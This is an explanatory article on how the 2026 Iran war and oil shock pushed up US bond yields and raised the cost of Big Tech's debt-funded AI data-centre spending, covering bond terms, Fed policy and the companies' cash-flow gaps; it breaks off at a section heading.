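# How the Iran war raised Big Tech's borrowing costs for AI in 2026

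## What was reported in March 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

In 2026 the largest American technology companies planned to spend far more on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence than in any earlier year, and were selling bonds to raise part of the money. In March the war between the United States, Israel and Iran cut oil supplies, and US market interest rates rose. Companies that sell bonds pay more interest when market rates rise, so the war affected businesses that have little to do with oil. The yield on the US government's 10-year bond, the usual benchmark for long-term borrowing in dollars, was just under 4% before the war and near 5% in early December. It is much less clear how much the rise cost the technology companies, or how far their own borrowing helped cause it.

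The companies are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large cloud data centres. The term fits Meta loosely. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) includes Meta because it invests on the same scale as the others, but notes that it is not really in the same business. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what these companies spend on buildings, chips and other assets that last for years.

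### The Reuters report of 30 March

On 30 March 2026 Reuters ran a column headlined "Bond blues hit Big Tech at the worst time". According to Devdiscourse's *Surging AI Capital Expenditure Faces Interest Rate Heat*, a summary of the column, US technology firms were planning $630 billion of AI capex in 2026 and more than $800 billion in 2027. They had long funded expansion from cash, but that cash was running down and they were selling more debt just as the war and the energy shock drove up market rates. Investors already doubted that the spending would pay off. A second summary, AllMind AI's *Bond blues hit Big Tech at the worst time*, gives the 2026 figure as "over $600 billion", so the $630 billion is best read as approximate.

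Reuters published two other relevant stories the day after the column. *US tech stocks struggle for safe haven appeal in Iran market fallout* (Krauskopf, 2026) listed higher yields among the pressures on technology shares, alongside worries about AI itself. *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* (Swift, 2026) reported a different argument, about energy, from Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and an oil shock also hurts the customers whose spending is supposed to justify the investment. Otto thought persistently high oil prices could force companies to revise their plans in the first half of the year, though none had yet signalled a cut.

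So the war might slow AI investment through energy costs and weaker growth, or through the cost of debt. Both can happen at once, which makes it hard to attribute any later change in spending to one of them. The Reuters column was about the cost of debt.

### Where the $630 billion came from

Reporters reached the $630 billion figure by adding up what four companies told investors at the start of the year. On 6 February, *Big Tech's quarter in four charts* (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026) gave a total of more than $630 billion for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and Fortune (2026) printed the same total that day. Amazon had announced $200 billion, Alphabet as much as $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Those three add up to $520 billion, which leaves about $110 billion for Microsoft. S&P Global (2026) put Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $495 billion, and subtracting the Alphabet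 and Amazon figures from that also leaves $110 billion.

Microsoft's spending is the least certain part of all these totals. Its financial year ends in June, and as of February it had given no figure for the calendar year. Patience used its quarterly spending to estimate a total for financial year 2026, which covers only the first half of the calendar year. Microsoft's spending had reached $37.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to GeekWire, a rate of $150 billion a year.

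The totals also differ because Alphabet and Meta gave ranges. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* used the midpoints and a low figure for Microsoft to get $610 billion. The table shows how much these choices alone change the total, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Midpoints of the ranges | Tops of the ranges | Tops of the ranges, Microsoft at its latest quarterly rate |
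|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 185 | 185 |
| Meta | 125 | 135 | 135 |
| Microsoft | 105 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 610 | 630 | 670 |

Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) gives a total of about $650 billion for the same four companies, which falls between the last two columns. A month later, *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, gave the same total for five companies, including Oracle. The two versions can't both be right, since Patience put Oracle's spending at about $50 billion. Only the four-company version fits what the companies had announced.

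Counts that include Oracle are higher. Patience put the total for the five companies at $660 billion to $690 billion. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), from the credit research firm CreditSights, projected about $750 billion, up from about $620 billion a month earlier. This was a forecast of what the companies would end up spending, and it proved a useful correction to the lower counts. Microsoft later estimated its calendar-year spending at $190 billion, as Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) reported on 1 May. That is $80 billion more than the February figures had implied for Microsoft. The $630 billion is best read as a low count of four companies' plans before the war.

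S&P Global's figure of $635 billion, which Swift reported, also covers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The $5 billion difference between it and the Reuters total is unimportant. The accompanying figures for earlier years were $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. By these figures, spending rose by two thirds in one year and nearly eightfold in seven.

The 2025 figure of $383 billion may, however, cover five companies instead of four. In January, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave the same figure as the total for five companies, including Apple. If the later comparison set four companies against five, it understated the growth. Bloomberg's own 2025 total for the four was $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), and a rise from there to $650 billion is 81%.

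S&P's totals also change over time because they average analysts' current expectations. In January, the total for 2026 was almost $500 billion. In late April, *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) put hyperscaler capex at $622 billion, up from $379 billion in 2025. The 2025 base had also changed, and the same note described expectations as still rising, so the drop from $635 billion is not evidence of a cut caused by the war.

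Not all of this money is for AI. GeekWire points out that Amazon's capex includes its retail warehouses and delivery network. Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) quotes chief executive Andy Jassy as saying the $200 billion would go "predominantly" to the cloud unit, with AI taking most of that share. "AI capex" in headlines usually means total capex at companies that are spending more mainly because of AI.

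The $670 billion in the last column of the table is 2.1% of US gross domestic product, which is roughly $32 trillion, and $630 billion is just under 2%. American railway building in the 1850s took about 2% of GDP, and the interstate highways took about 0.4%. These percentages compare only scale, since some of the companies' spending goes to sites and equipment abroad. That scale explains why a change in four companies' borrowing costs could interest people who own none of their shares.

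### How a bond's price becomes an interest rate

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell on. The company that issues it receives money up front, pays a fixed amount of interest each year, and repays the face value at the end of the loan, when the bond matures. The **coupon** is the annual interest payment as a percentage of face value. A $100 bond with a 4% coupon pays its holder $4 a year.

The **yield** is the annual return a buyer gets at the bond's current price, counting both the coupons and any gain or loss by maturity. Suppose that 30-year bond with its 4% coupon sold for $100, and soon afterwards similar new bonds offer 5%. Nobody will now pay $100 for the old bond, so its price has to drop to about $85, where it also returns 5%. Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions, so "bond blues" in the Reuters headline means that prices are falling and rates are rising.

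Such moves can be large on long bonds. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) described a 30-year Oracle bond trading at 65 cents on the dollar, about 8% below its October peak. Alarm about AI debt does not explain the whole discount to face value, because an 8% fall to 65 cents implies a peak of about 71 cents, so most of the discount existed before the autumn sell-off. The falling price did not change Oracle's payments on that bond, but it makes the next bond more expensive to issue, because a company has to set the new coupon close to the yield investors demand that day.

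Yields move by small amounts, so traders measure the changes in **basis points**. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise from 4% to 4.5% is 50 basis points.

### Treasury yield plus credit spread

Investors treat US government bonds, called Treasuries, as the closest thing to a dollar loan without risk of default. A company has to offer more. The **credit spread** is the extra yield that a company's bond pays above a Treasury of the same maturity, and it gives the identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

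**yield on a new company bond = Treasury yield + credit spread**

If the Treasury yield is 4% and the spread is 1 percentage point, a company borrows at 5%. If the Treasury yield rises to 4.5% and the spread stays the same, the company borrows at 5.5%. If investors also want an extra quarter of a point for holding its debt, it borrows at 5.75%. The first half point of that increase comes from the market for government debt, and the last quarter point comes from investors' view of the company or from the amount of debt it is trying to sell.

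The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why either part moved. The two parts also need not move together. Robert Tipp of the asset manager PGIM Fixed Income argued in March that a general rise in yields gives investors another reason to move from government securities to company bonds (quoted in Transport Topics). If that is right, higher Treasury yields can attract buyers who hold spreads down, so a company's borrowing costs rise slightly less than Treasury yields do.

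Before the war, spreads were low for the strongest borrowers. In February, Alphabet sold dollar bonds at less than 1 percentage point over Treasuries, according to Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026). On 10 March, less than two weeks into the conflict, Amazon raised $37 billion by selling bonds in eleven portions, with maturities from two to 50 years. For the 50-year portion, the banks managing the sale first suggested a spread of 1.55 percentage points and finished at 1.3, or 130 basis points, as Transport Topics reported.

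They could trim the spread because investors had ordered about $126 billion of the bonds. The **cover ratio**, which is orders divided by the amount sold, was 3.4. The orders were among the largest any company had drawn, but the ratio was below the 4.1 average for comparable US deals so far that year. It was also below the ratio of nearly 5 for hyperscalers in February, a figure Fortune (2026) attributed to Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo. A very large sale can attract a record sum and still have a lower cover ratio than a small one. Cover ratios also overstate demand somewhat, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more than they want.

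The **new-issue concession** is the extra yield a company offers on a new bond, compared with its existing bonds, to persuade investors to buy a large amount at once. Analysts put it at roughly 10 to 15 basis points on an Alphabet sale in August, CTV News reported. The new bond's credit spread already includes the concession, so adding it to the identity as a third item would count it twice. The concession is also different from the quarter point that Amazon's banks took off during the sale, which is how far the final terms moved from the opening suggestion.

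**Investment grade** means a credit rating of BBB- or better from S&P, or Baa3 or better from Moody's. Many insurers, pension funds and bond funds are allowed to buy little or no debt rated below that. Amazon is rated well above this minimum, and Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents Investment Management cautioned in the same Transport Topics story that the success of its sale was therefore a poor guide to the wider credit market.

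### Market rates and the Federal Reserve's rate

The interest rates that rose in March were market rates, the yields at which investors were willing to hold bonds for years or decades. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not raise the rate it sets for overnight lending between banks, which is what news reports often mean by "interest rates." A 10-year yield depends heavily on where investors expect the overnight rate to go, and those expectations can change in an afternoon without a decision from the Fed.

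Long-term market rates matter most to hyperscalers. Their chips may need replacing after a few years, but their buildings, land and power connections can last 20 to 30, so they have good reason to fix their interest costs for a similar period (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Their bond sales fit this. By late May, hyperscalers accounted for 13% of the year's new 10-year investment-grade dollar bonds but more than 30% of the 30-year ones, about $32 billion, according to the bond manager PIMCO. An unchanged Fed rate did little to protect companies that borrow this way. It helps borrowers with floating-rate bank loans more, because their interest resets every few months in line with short-term rates.

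## How the war raised US interest rates

The 10-year Treasury yield closed at 3.97% on Friday 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel began joint air strikes on Iran. It was above 4.4% four weeks later and 5.07% on 2 December. Oil prices caused the March rise fairly directly. The larger rise after March depended more on how the Federal Reserve was likely to respond to inflation, and the war was only one cause of that inflation.

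### The loss of oil from the Gulf

Iran responded to the strikes by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, which before the war carried around 20 million barrels of oil a day, about a fifth of the world's total. In March the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its member countries' emergency oil stocks, reported that this flow had almost stopped. The IEA called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *War with Iran sent Brent crude back above US$100 and stocks sank* (2026) cites the agency's estimate that Gulf countries had cut production by at least 10 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply, because few ships were loading and storage tanks were filling up.

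On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to make a record 400 million barrels available from their reserves. That equals only about 40 days of the lost output, and the agency called it a stopgap. Brent crude, the international benchmark, came close to $120 a barrel early in the month and settled at $100.46 the day after the agreement. By 30 March it was above $114 (Ma, 2026, *Bond yields are falling even as oil tops $102*), and American drivers were paying $3.99 a gallon for petrol, $1.01 more than a month earlier.

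Oil traders expected the shortage to pass. The price of crude for delivery the next month rose about 50% between the Federal Reserve's January and March meetings, but the price for much later delivery rose far less, according to its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for 17–18 March. The traders were too optimistic, as Brent still cost $95 a barrel in early September, six months into the war, according to Axios' *Markets can't ignore the war anymore*.

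### From the oil price to bond yields

Higher oil prices raise consumer prices almost immediately through petrol and diesel, and more slowly through freight, air fares and energy-intensive goods. Investors therefore raised their inflation forecasts, which can be measured with inflation swaps. In an inflation swap, one party pays a fixed rate and receives the actual inflation rate, so the fixed rate in effect reflects expected inflation. The one-year rate rose by nearly 50 basis points between the January and March meetings, while rates for the years after that barely moved. Investors expected inflation to jump in 2026 and then return to normal.

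Even a temporary burst of inflation made it harder for the Fed to cut its overnight rate, the federal funds rate, which it had lowered to a range of 3.5% to 3.75% in December 2025. At the start of 2026 investors expected several more cuts, but by early April they expected none until late 2027, Newsday reported. Most of that change happened within a few weeks. On 18 March, Cooper (2026) found in *Fed Review* that investors were pricing in only 18 basis points of cuts for the rest of the year, less than one quarter-point cut. In late March, according to Connect CRE, investors expected the rate at the end of 2026 to be nearly 75 basis points higher than they had expected before the war.

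These expectations affect bond yields because an investor can either buy a 10-year bond or lend overnight repeatedly for ten years. When the expected return on overnight lending rises, the bond has to offer a higher yield too. On Friday 27 March, the 10-year yield reached 4.48%, half a percentage point above its level before the war.

The starting date makes that rise look somewhat larger than it was, because yields were unusually low when the war began. They had fallen in February, partly because investors worried that AI would ruin some software businesses. Between the January and March meetings, the 10-year yield changed little. In late February 2025 it had been 4.42%, according to YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026), which republishes the Fed's figures. So in March the war took the yield back to about where it had been a year before, and the multi-year highs came later.

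### Why investors sold Treasuries in a war

Investors responded to the Iran war by selling Treasuries, which they usually buy during wars and financial panics. They usually buy because the US government is very unlikely to default, the market is so large that holders can sell at any time, and a crisis often leads to a recession in which the Fed cuts rates and bond prices rise. By Tuesday 3 March the 10-year yield was above 4.06%, and Catenaa's *Treasury Yields Rise on Iran Inflation Fear* (2026) attributed the selling to investors fearing inflation more than they wanted safety.

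Treasuries are safe against default but not against inflation. A bond that pays $4 a year for ten years is worth less if prices are expected to rise faster over those years. An oil shock makes faster inflation more likely. It also makes rate cuts, another usual reason to buy Treasuries, less likely. The dollar still rose moderately in March, helped by its reputation as a haven and because the United States exports more energy than it imports. But investors were less willing to lend dollars for ten years at a fixed rate.

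Earlier oil wars did not all have this effect. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, yields rose briefly and then fell. *Treasury Bond Yields Don't Lie* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), which compares the two wars, argues that higher expected inflation must raise yields unless expected growth collapses at the same time. In early 2026 there was no sign of a collapse. Inflation had also been above the Fed's 2% target since early 2021. In January 2026, before the war, consumer prices excluding food and energy were 3.1% higher than a year earlier. Investors therefore had less reason than in a period of low inflation to assume that the Fed would ignore a jump in oil prices.

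War spending is a weaker explanation. TipsWatch's *Chaos of war bolsters 10-year real yield heading into this week's auction* (2026) attributed part of the rise in long-term yields to government borrowing for the attack on Iran. Towfighi's *The world's most important market is flashing red about the Iran war* compares the war's cost by late July, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put at $37.5 billion, with a Treasury market of roughly $30 trillion. The cost was a little over 0.1% of the debt that investors already held. The total federal deficit, at around 6% of GDP, is a much better reason to worry about the supply of Treasuries, but it was about as large before the war.

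### The parts of a long-term yield

Economists divide a long-term yield in two ways. One of them separates what investors expect the Fed to do from what they charge for uncertainty:

**10-year yield = average overnight rate expected over the ten years + term premium**

The **term premium** is the extra yield that investors want for holding one long bond instead of repeatedly lending for short periods. It compensates them for the risk that inflation or interest rates turn out higher than expected. Economists can't observe the premium directly, so they estimate it with models. The Fed's best-known estimate, which comes from a model that Kim and Wright published in 2005, was 0.65 percentage points on 24 April, according to FRED's *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond* (2026).

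The other division separates inflation from the return after inflation:

**10-year yield = real yield + inflation compensation**

The **real yield** is easier to measure, because the Treasury also sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). Their yield is a return on top of inflation. The difference between the yield on an ordinary Treasury and the yield on TIPS of the same maturity is inflation compensation, which traders call the breakeven rate. On 2 December the ordinary 10-year yield was 5.07% and the TIPS yield was 2.91%, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026), so inflation compensation was 2.16%. This is only a rough forecast of inflation, because it includes a premium for the risk that the forecast is wrong.

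Expected Fed policy can't easily account for the whole rise in the 10-year yield in March, which is why the term premium matters. If investors expected the overnight rate to be 75 basis points higher than before for one year, its expected average over ten years would rise by 7.5 basis points. If they expected the difference to last three years, the average would rise by 22.5. The yield had risen by almost 50. Either investors expected higher rates for more than six years, which fits badly with their belief that the inflation would be brief, or they were also demanding a larger term premium.

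The Fed's market staff told the March meeting that changes in term premiums probably made up a substantial fraction of the changes in yields, and pointed to the general uncertainty the war had caused. According to the minutes of the 28–29 April meeting, they attributed the move in the 2-year yield since the war began mainly to a sizeable rise in expected inflation, partly offset by a fall in expected real rates. Economists would expect this combination when a loss of supply both raises prices and hurts growth. For the 10-year yield, expected inflation had risen much less and risk premiums had gone up.

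An oil shock should raise inflation compensation more on short-term bonds than on long-term ones, because a year of expensive oil is half the life of a 2-year bond but only a tenth of the life of a 10-year one. LPL Financial's *Treasury Market* reported 2-year inflation compensation above 3% for the first time since the previous April. By contrast, real yields on 10-year bonds had hardly changed since the start of the year. On 19 March the Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.896% (TipsWatch, *10-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 1.896%*, 2026), compared with 1.940% in January.

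Other estimates give the term premium a smaller role. *The Change in 10 Year Yields* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, calculates that the 10-year real yield rose 22 basis points between 27 February and 30 April, and attributes 15 of them to higher expected real rates. The estimated size of the premium depends on the model, so a difference of 10 basis points between two estimates doesn't mean much. The evidence that the premium rose in March is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

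### The 10-year yield from February to December

The table gives the 10-year yield beside the main events in the war, the oil market and the Fed's calendar. Official yields come from the Treasury or the Fed. The others are market prices reported in the news that day, or simple calculations from those prices.

| Date in 2026 | 10-year yield, % | Type of figure | Oil, the war and the Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
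| 23 February | 4.03 | Official | Before the strikes |
| 27 February | 3.97 | Market price | Last trading day before the strikes |
| Mid-March | 4.26 | Market price | Hormuz almost closed; Brent settles at $100.46 |
| 27 March | 4.44, after a high of 4.48 | Market price | Hormuz still under Iran's control; Brent about $112 |
| 30 March | 4.35 | Market price | Brent above $114; more US troops on their way |
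| About 20 May | 4.67 | Calculated | Cease-fire since April; peace talks |
| 23 July | 4.71 | Market price | Fighting has resumed; Brent reaches $100 |
| Early September | About 4.8 | Market price | Tensions rising again; Brent $95 |
| 30 September | 5.29 | Official | Two weeks after the Fed's first rate rise |
| 30 October | 4.94 | Official | Two days after the Fed left its rate unchanged |
| 30 November | 4.93 | Official | Nine days before the Fed's last meeting of the year |
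| 1 December | 5.06 | Official | Investors certain of a rise on 9 December |
| 2 December | 5.07 | Official | No change in the outlook for the Fed |

The May figure is the 27 February yield plus the 70-basis-point rise reported by Econbrowser. The September and October figures are the Treasury's own, taken from EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). Yields change during the day, so reports for the same date can differ. On 1 December, for example, Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported 4.979% during Asian trading, and the official figure later that day was 5.06%.

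The two sides announced a cease-fire in the first half of April, but oil prices stayed high and reached another peak in May. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, and oil fell. The agreement broke down within weeks. Attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz restarted the fighting in July, President Trump declared the memorandum "over", and hostilities spread to the Red Sea. Brent crude briefly rose above $100 in late July for the first time since May (Annaly, 2026). It dropped to the low $80s in early August and was back at $95 a month later.

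Yields followed oil prices from week to week. In early September, a Morgan Stanley analysis found that the correlation between oil prices and the 10-year yield was close to its strongest in five years. But the yield at a given oil price rose over the year. With Brent at about $100, the 10-year yield was 4.26% in mid-March and 4.71% on 23 July. In September the yield was higher still, though oil was slightly cheaper. Oil prices help explain the yield's short-term moves, but something else was raising it over the year.

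The 30-year yield, which matters more to companies financing buildings, moved in the same direction. It reached its highest level since 2007 in May. It was 5.64% on 30 September and 5.42% on 2 December.

### Why yields kept rising after March

The rise came mainly from higher real yields, not higher expected inflation. The 10-year yield had risen 70 basis points by about 20 May, and the real yield accounted for 46 of them. Econbrowser's *Yield Curve Steepening* (2026) shows that by 29 May, a Fed model's estimates of expected inflation over five and ten years were back where they had been the day before the war. 5-year inflation compensation fell from 2.56% in late March, according to FRED's *5-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* (2026), to the 2.19% that the Fed's figures imply for 2 December. The 10-year real yield rose by about a percentage point between the March auction and early December,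 more than the ordinary 10-year yield did over roughly the same period.

Annual consumer price inflation rose from 2.8% in January to 4.1% in May, with energy up 24%. But investors came to believe that the Fed would act against inflation. That belief lowers the part of the yield that reflects expected inflation in later years, and raises the part that reflects the interest rates investors expect the Fed to set. The Federal Reserve's minutes for 28–29 July describe both effects. Oil had jumped since the June meeting, yet inflation compensation hardly responded, and Treasury yields rose 25 to 30 basis points entirely through real rates. Fed staff attributed a drop in short-term inflation compensation partly to the strong resolve that investors saw in the Fed's June statement.

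The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, shows that the 2-year yield had risen about 60 basis points since the start of the year and the 10-year about 35. This fits the explanation that expected Fed policy had changed, which should affect short maturities most. The report gives two reasons for the change in expectations: the war's effect on inflation and, unrelated to the war, more confidence that the labour market was stable.

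Several other causes were also unrelated to oil. Econbrowser took the rise in real yields as a sign that a stronger economy was increasing demand for credit. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Jerome Powell as Fed chairman in May, stopped giving investors guidance about future decisions, and said in July that this may have contributed to the rise in borrowing costs. Tom Tzitzouris of the research firm Baird Strategas told Towfighi that uncertainty about Warsh was probably the biggest driver of yields then. Axios also listed government deficits and the AI boom, whose borrowing competes with the government's for investors' money.

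The 110-basis-point rise between 27 February and 2 December overstates the war's effect. The half-point rise in March is a better guide to the oil shock's own effect, although some of it was a rebound from February's low. After March, the war affected rates mainly by keeping inflation high enough to stop the Fed from cutting, and this effect is very hard to separate from other causes of the same result.

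### The Fed's decisions

Fed officials disagreed from the start about how to respond to the oil shock. At the March meeting, most worried that a long war would hurt employment and call for lower rates, while many saw a risk that inflation would call for higher ones (Treasury & Risk, 2026). According to *Fed minutes show growing openness to rate hikes at March meeting* (Schneider, 2026), some officials wanted the Fed's public statement to allow for a move in either direction. The Fed left its rate at 3.5% to 3.75% in both March and April.

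The Fed voted unanimously to leave its interest rate unchanged in June, at Warsh's first meeting as chairman, as Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady in Warsh's first meeting* reported that day. But officials' median forecast for inflation in 2026 rose to 3.6%, from 2.7% in March. Nine officials now thought a rate rise would be justified before the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. Market rates rose that day, including a jump in the 2-year Treasury yield, which may be why some web pages wrongly state that the Fed raised its rate.

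The minutes of the Fed's June meeting showed a split over the causes of inflation, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). One group saw continuing pressure on prices from the building of AI data centres, while another was more confident that falling energy prices would calm inflation. Then the fighting resumed and energy prices stopped falling. In July, three of the twelve voting members wanted an immediate quarter-point rise, but the other nine, including Warsh, voted to wait, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent*.

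The Fed raised its target range for interest rates to between 3.75% and 4% on 16 September, in a unanimous vote. It was the first rise since 2023. In *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, Irwin (2026) described it as a response to inflation that had been above target for nearly six years and had picked up again because of the war. Energy prices had risen further in the weeks before the meeting, but Warsh had been arguing that the problem was wider than oil. In August he said that 54% of the 199 components in the Fed's preferred price index had risen more than 3% in a year (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*). The evidence that inflation was this broad is mixed, because a Dallas Fed inflation measure that leaves out the most extreme price changes had fallen to 2.4% in May, from 2.6% a year earlier.

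At the Fed's September meeting, 12 of 18 officials expected one more rate rise in 2026 and another four expected two. The Fed left rates unchanged on 28 October. In late October traders put the chance of a December rise at about 70%, and by 1 December they had fully priced in a quarter-point rise on 9 December. They also expected increases totalling 78 basis points by mid-2027, which would bring the overnight rate to almost 4.7%.

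In early December, the overnight rate was only a quarter of a percentage point higher than before the war, while the 10-year yield was more than one point higher. Companies that sold long-term bonds in the spring and summer paid interest rates that already reflected increases the Fed had not yet made.

### The argument that expensive oil would lower yields

On 30 March, the day of the Reuters column about Big Tech's bonds, many investors thought yields had already peaked. Brent rose 1.7% that morning, but the 10-year yield fell 9 basis points to 4.35%. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, told clients that the risk to growth was starting to matter more than the risk of inflation. Michael Brown, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, argued that an energy shock raises inflation for a while but also takes spending power from households and businesses. He thought central banks would make the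 damage worse by raising rates, and that investors were expecting far too many increases.

The argument was reasonable, since most Fed officials had raised the same worry about employment two weeks earlier and bonds had behaved roughly this way in the Gulf War. Economists at Bank of America tied it to the oil price. With US crude between $80 and $100, they thought inflation was a far greater risk than unemployment and rate rises were the most plausible outcome. Above $100, they expected the two risks to become more balanced, because people who cannot afford fuel buy less of other things too.

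The recession view was wrong about 2026. The 10-year yield was about 30 basis points higher by late May and almost a percentage point higher at the end of September. Unemployment fell from 4.4% in February to 4.2% in June, and private employers added jobs faster in the second quarter than in the first. On 30 November Jay Barry, head of global rates strategy at J.P. Morgan, said the labour market was at full employment. Brown was right that inflation would jump, but thought investors were wrong to expect the Fed to raise rates, which it eventually did.

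Bank of America's version was more accurate because it depended on how high oil prices rose and how long they stayed there. Brent was above $114 at the end of March, but between July and September it traded mostly between the low $80s and $100, and US crude usually costs a little less. Those prices were close to the range in which the bank had expected the Fed to raise rates, and the Fed did raise them. Oil did not stay well above $100 for many months, so 2026 offers little evidence of how that would have affected yields.

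AI investment, which had little to do with oil, also supported the American economy. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 11% in the first quarter, and the Fed attributed most of that strength to AI infrastructure. The technology companies' spending therefore helped the country avoid a recession that would have lowered their borrowing costs.

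## Why companies with large cash flows began to borrow

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion between July and September 2026 but spent $9.1 billion more cash than its businesses brought in, according to Rijo's (2026) *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In August, Advisor Perspectives called all five hyperscalers "extraordinarily profitable", even though their combined capital spending had overtaken the cash from their operations.

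A company can be profitable and short of cash at the same time because it has to pay its suppliers for a data centre now, while its accounts spread the cost over the years the centre will be in use. Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment that quarter. It deducted only $8.4 billion from its profit as depreciation, the share of past purchases counted as a cost of the current period.

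### The funding gap

Whether a company needs outside money depends on a short sum:

**operating cash flow − capex − buybacks and dividends = surplus (or, if negative, funding gap)**

Operating cash flow is the cash a company receives from customers minus the cash it spends running the business, including wages, tax and interest. Subtracting capital expenditure (capex) gives free cash flow. Companies return cash to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, which are purchases of their own shares. If free cash flow minus these payments is below zero, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares.

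Microsoft still had cash left after paying its shareholders. Its free cash flow was $19.6 billion in April–June 2026, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Its payments to shareholders vary little. They were $10.2 billion in July–September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release, and $10.7 billion a year earlier, according to a summary by VectorShift. If it also paid about $10 billion in April–June, it had more than $9 billion left that quarter. Free cash flow stayed positive in July–September, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide between Microsoft and rivals that depend more on capital markets.

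Leasing makes Microsoft's position look somewhat better than it is. The company has signed data centre leases worth $329.1 billion that have not yet started, and the rent will use cash in later years.

Alphabet's position changed within a year. The table shows its cash flows in billions of dollars, rounded.

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
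| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 | 127.1 |
| Capex | 24.0 | 51.4 | 132.0 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 | −4.8 |

Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026, so its funding gap was $9.1 billion plus its dividend. It raised $41.1 billion, with $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, probably to cover the fourth quarter as well. Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan for the year. If its operations brought in $42.3 billion again, the gap for the two quarters would be $30 billion to $40 billion before dividends, close to the amount it raised.

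Some of the third-quarter shortfall may be temporary. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but its operating cash flow fell 13% because $17.4 billion went into items such as inventory, tax payments and bills customers had not yet paid. Without those uses of cash, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Alphabet now sells systems built on its own AI chips, and if the extra inventory consists of these, the cash will return when customers pay. But even an operating cash flow of $60 billion would not cover the capex planned for the fourth quarter.

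Amazon had a much larger gap. In the 12 months to September 2026, its operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). Operating cash flow rose by $38 billion, but spending on property and equipment rose by $95 billion. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 capex plan by 10% to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

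### Capex grew faster than cash flow

The gap was predictable from prewar growth rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted curves to the five hyperscalers' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capex about 70%. At those rates, capex would go from half of operating cash flow to all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI expected capex to overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

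They crossed slightly earlier, in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives. Epoch AI's trend curves projected that Alphabet's capex would pass its operating cash flow in early 2027, but Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public in 2004, Fortune reported in July. On the same curves, Meta's capex would pass its operating cash flow in late 2027 and Microsoft's in 2028, while Oracle's already had.

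In May, analysts expected the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to fall to $4 billion in the third quarter, from an average of $45 billion a quarter since the pandemic, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters figures showing that analysts expected the five hyperscalers' annual capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but the cash coming in to rise by only about $340 billion. The companies would need other funding for the difference of nearly $200 billion a year.

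So the war did not create the need to borrow. It raised the price of money that the companies were going to need anyway.

### Why they borrowed while they still had cash

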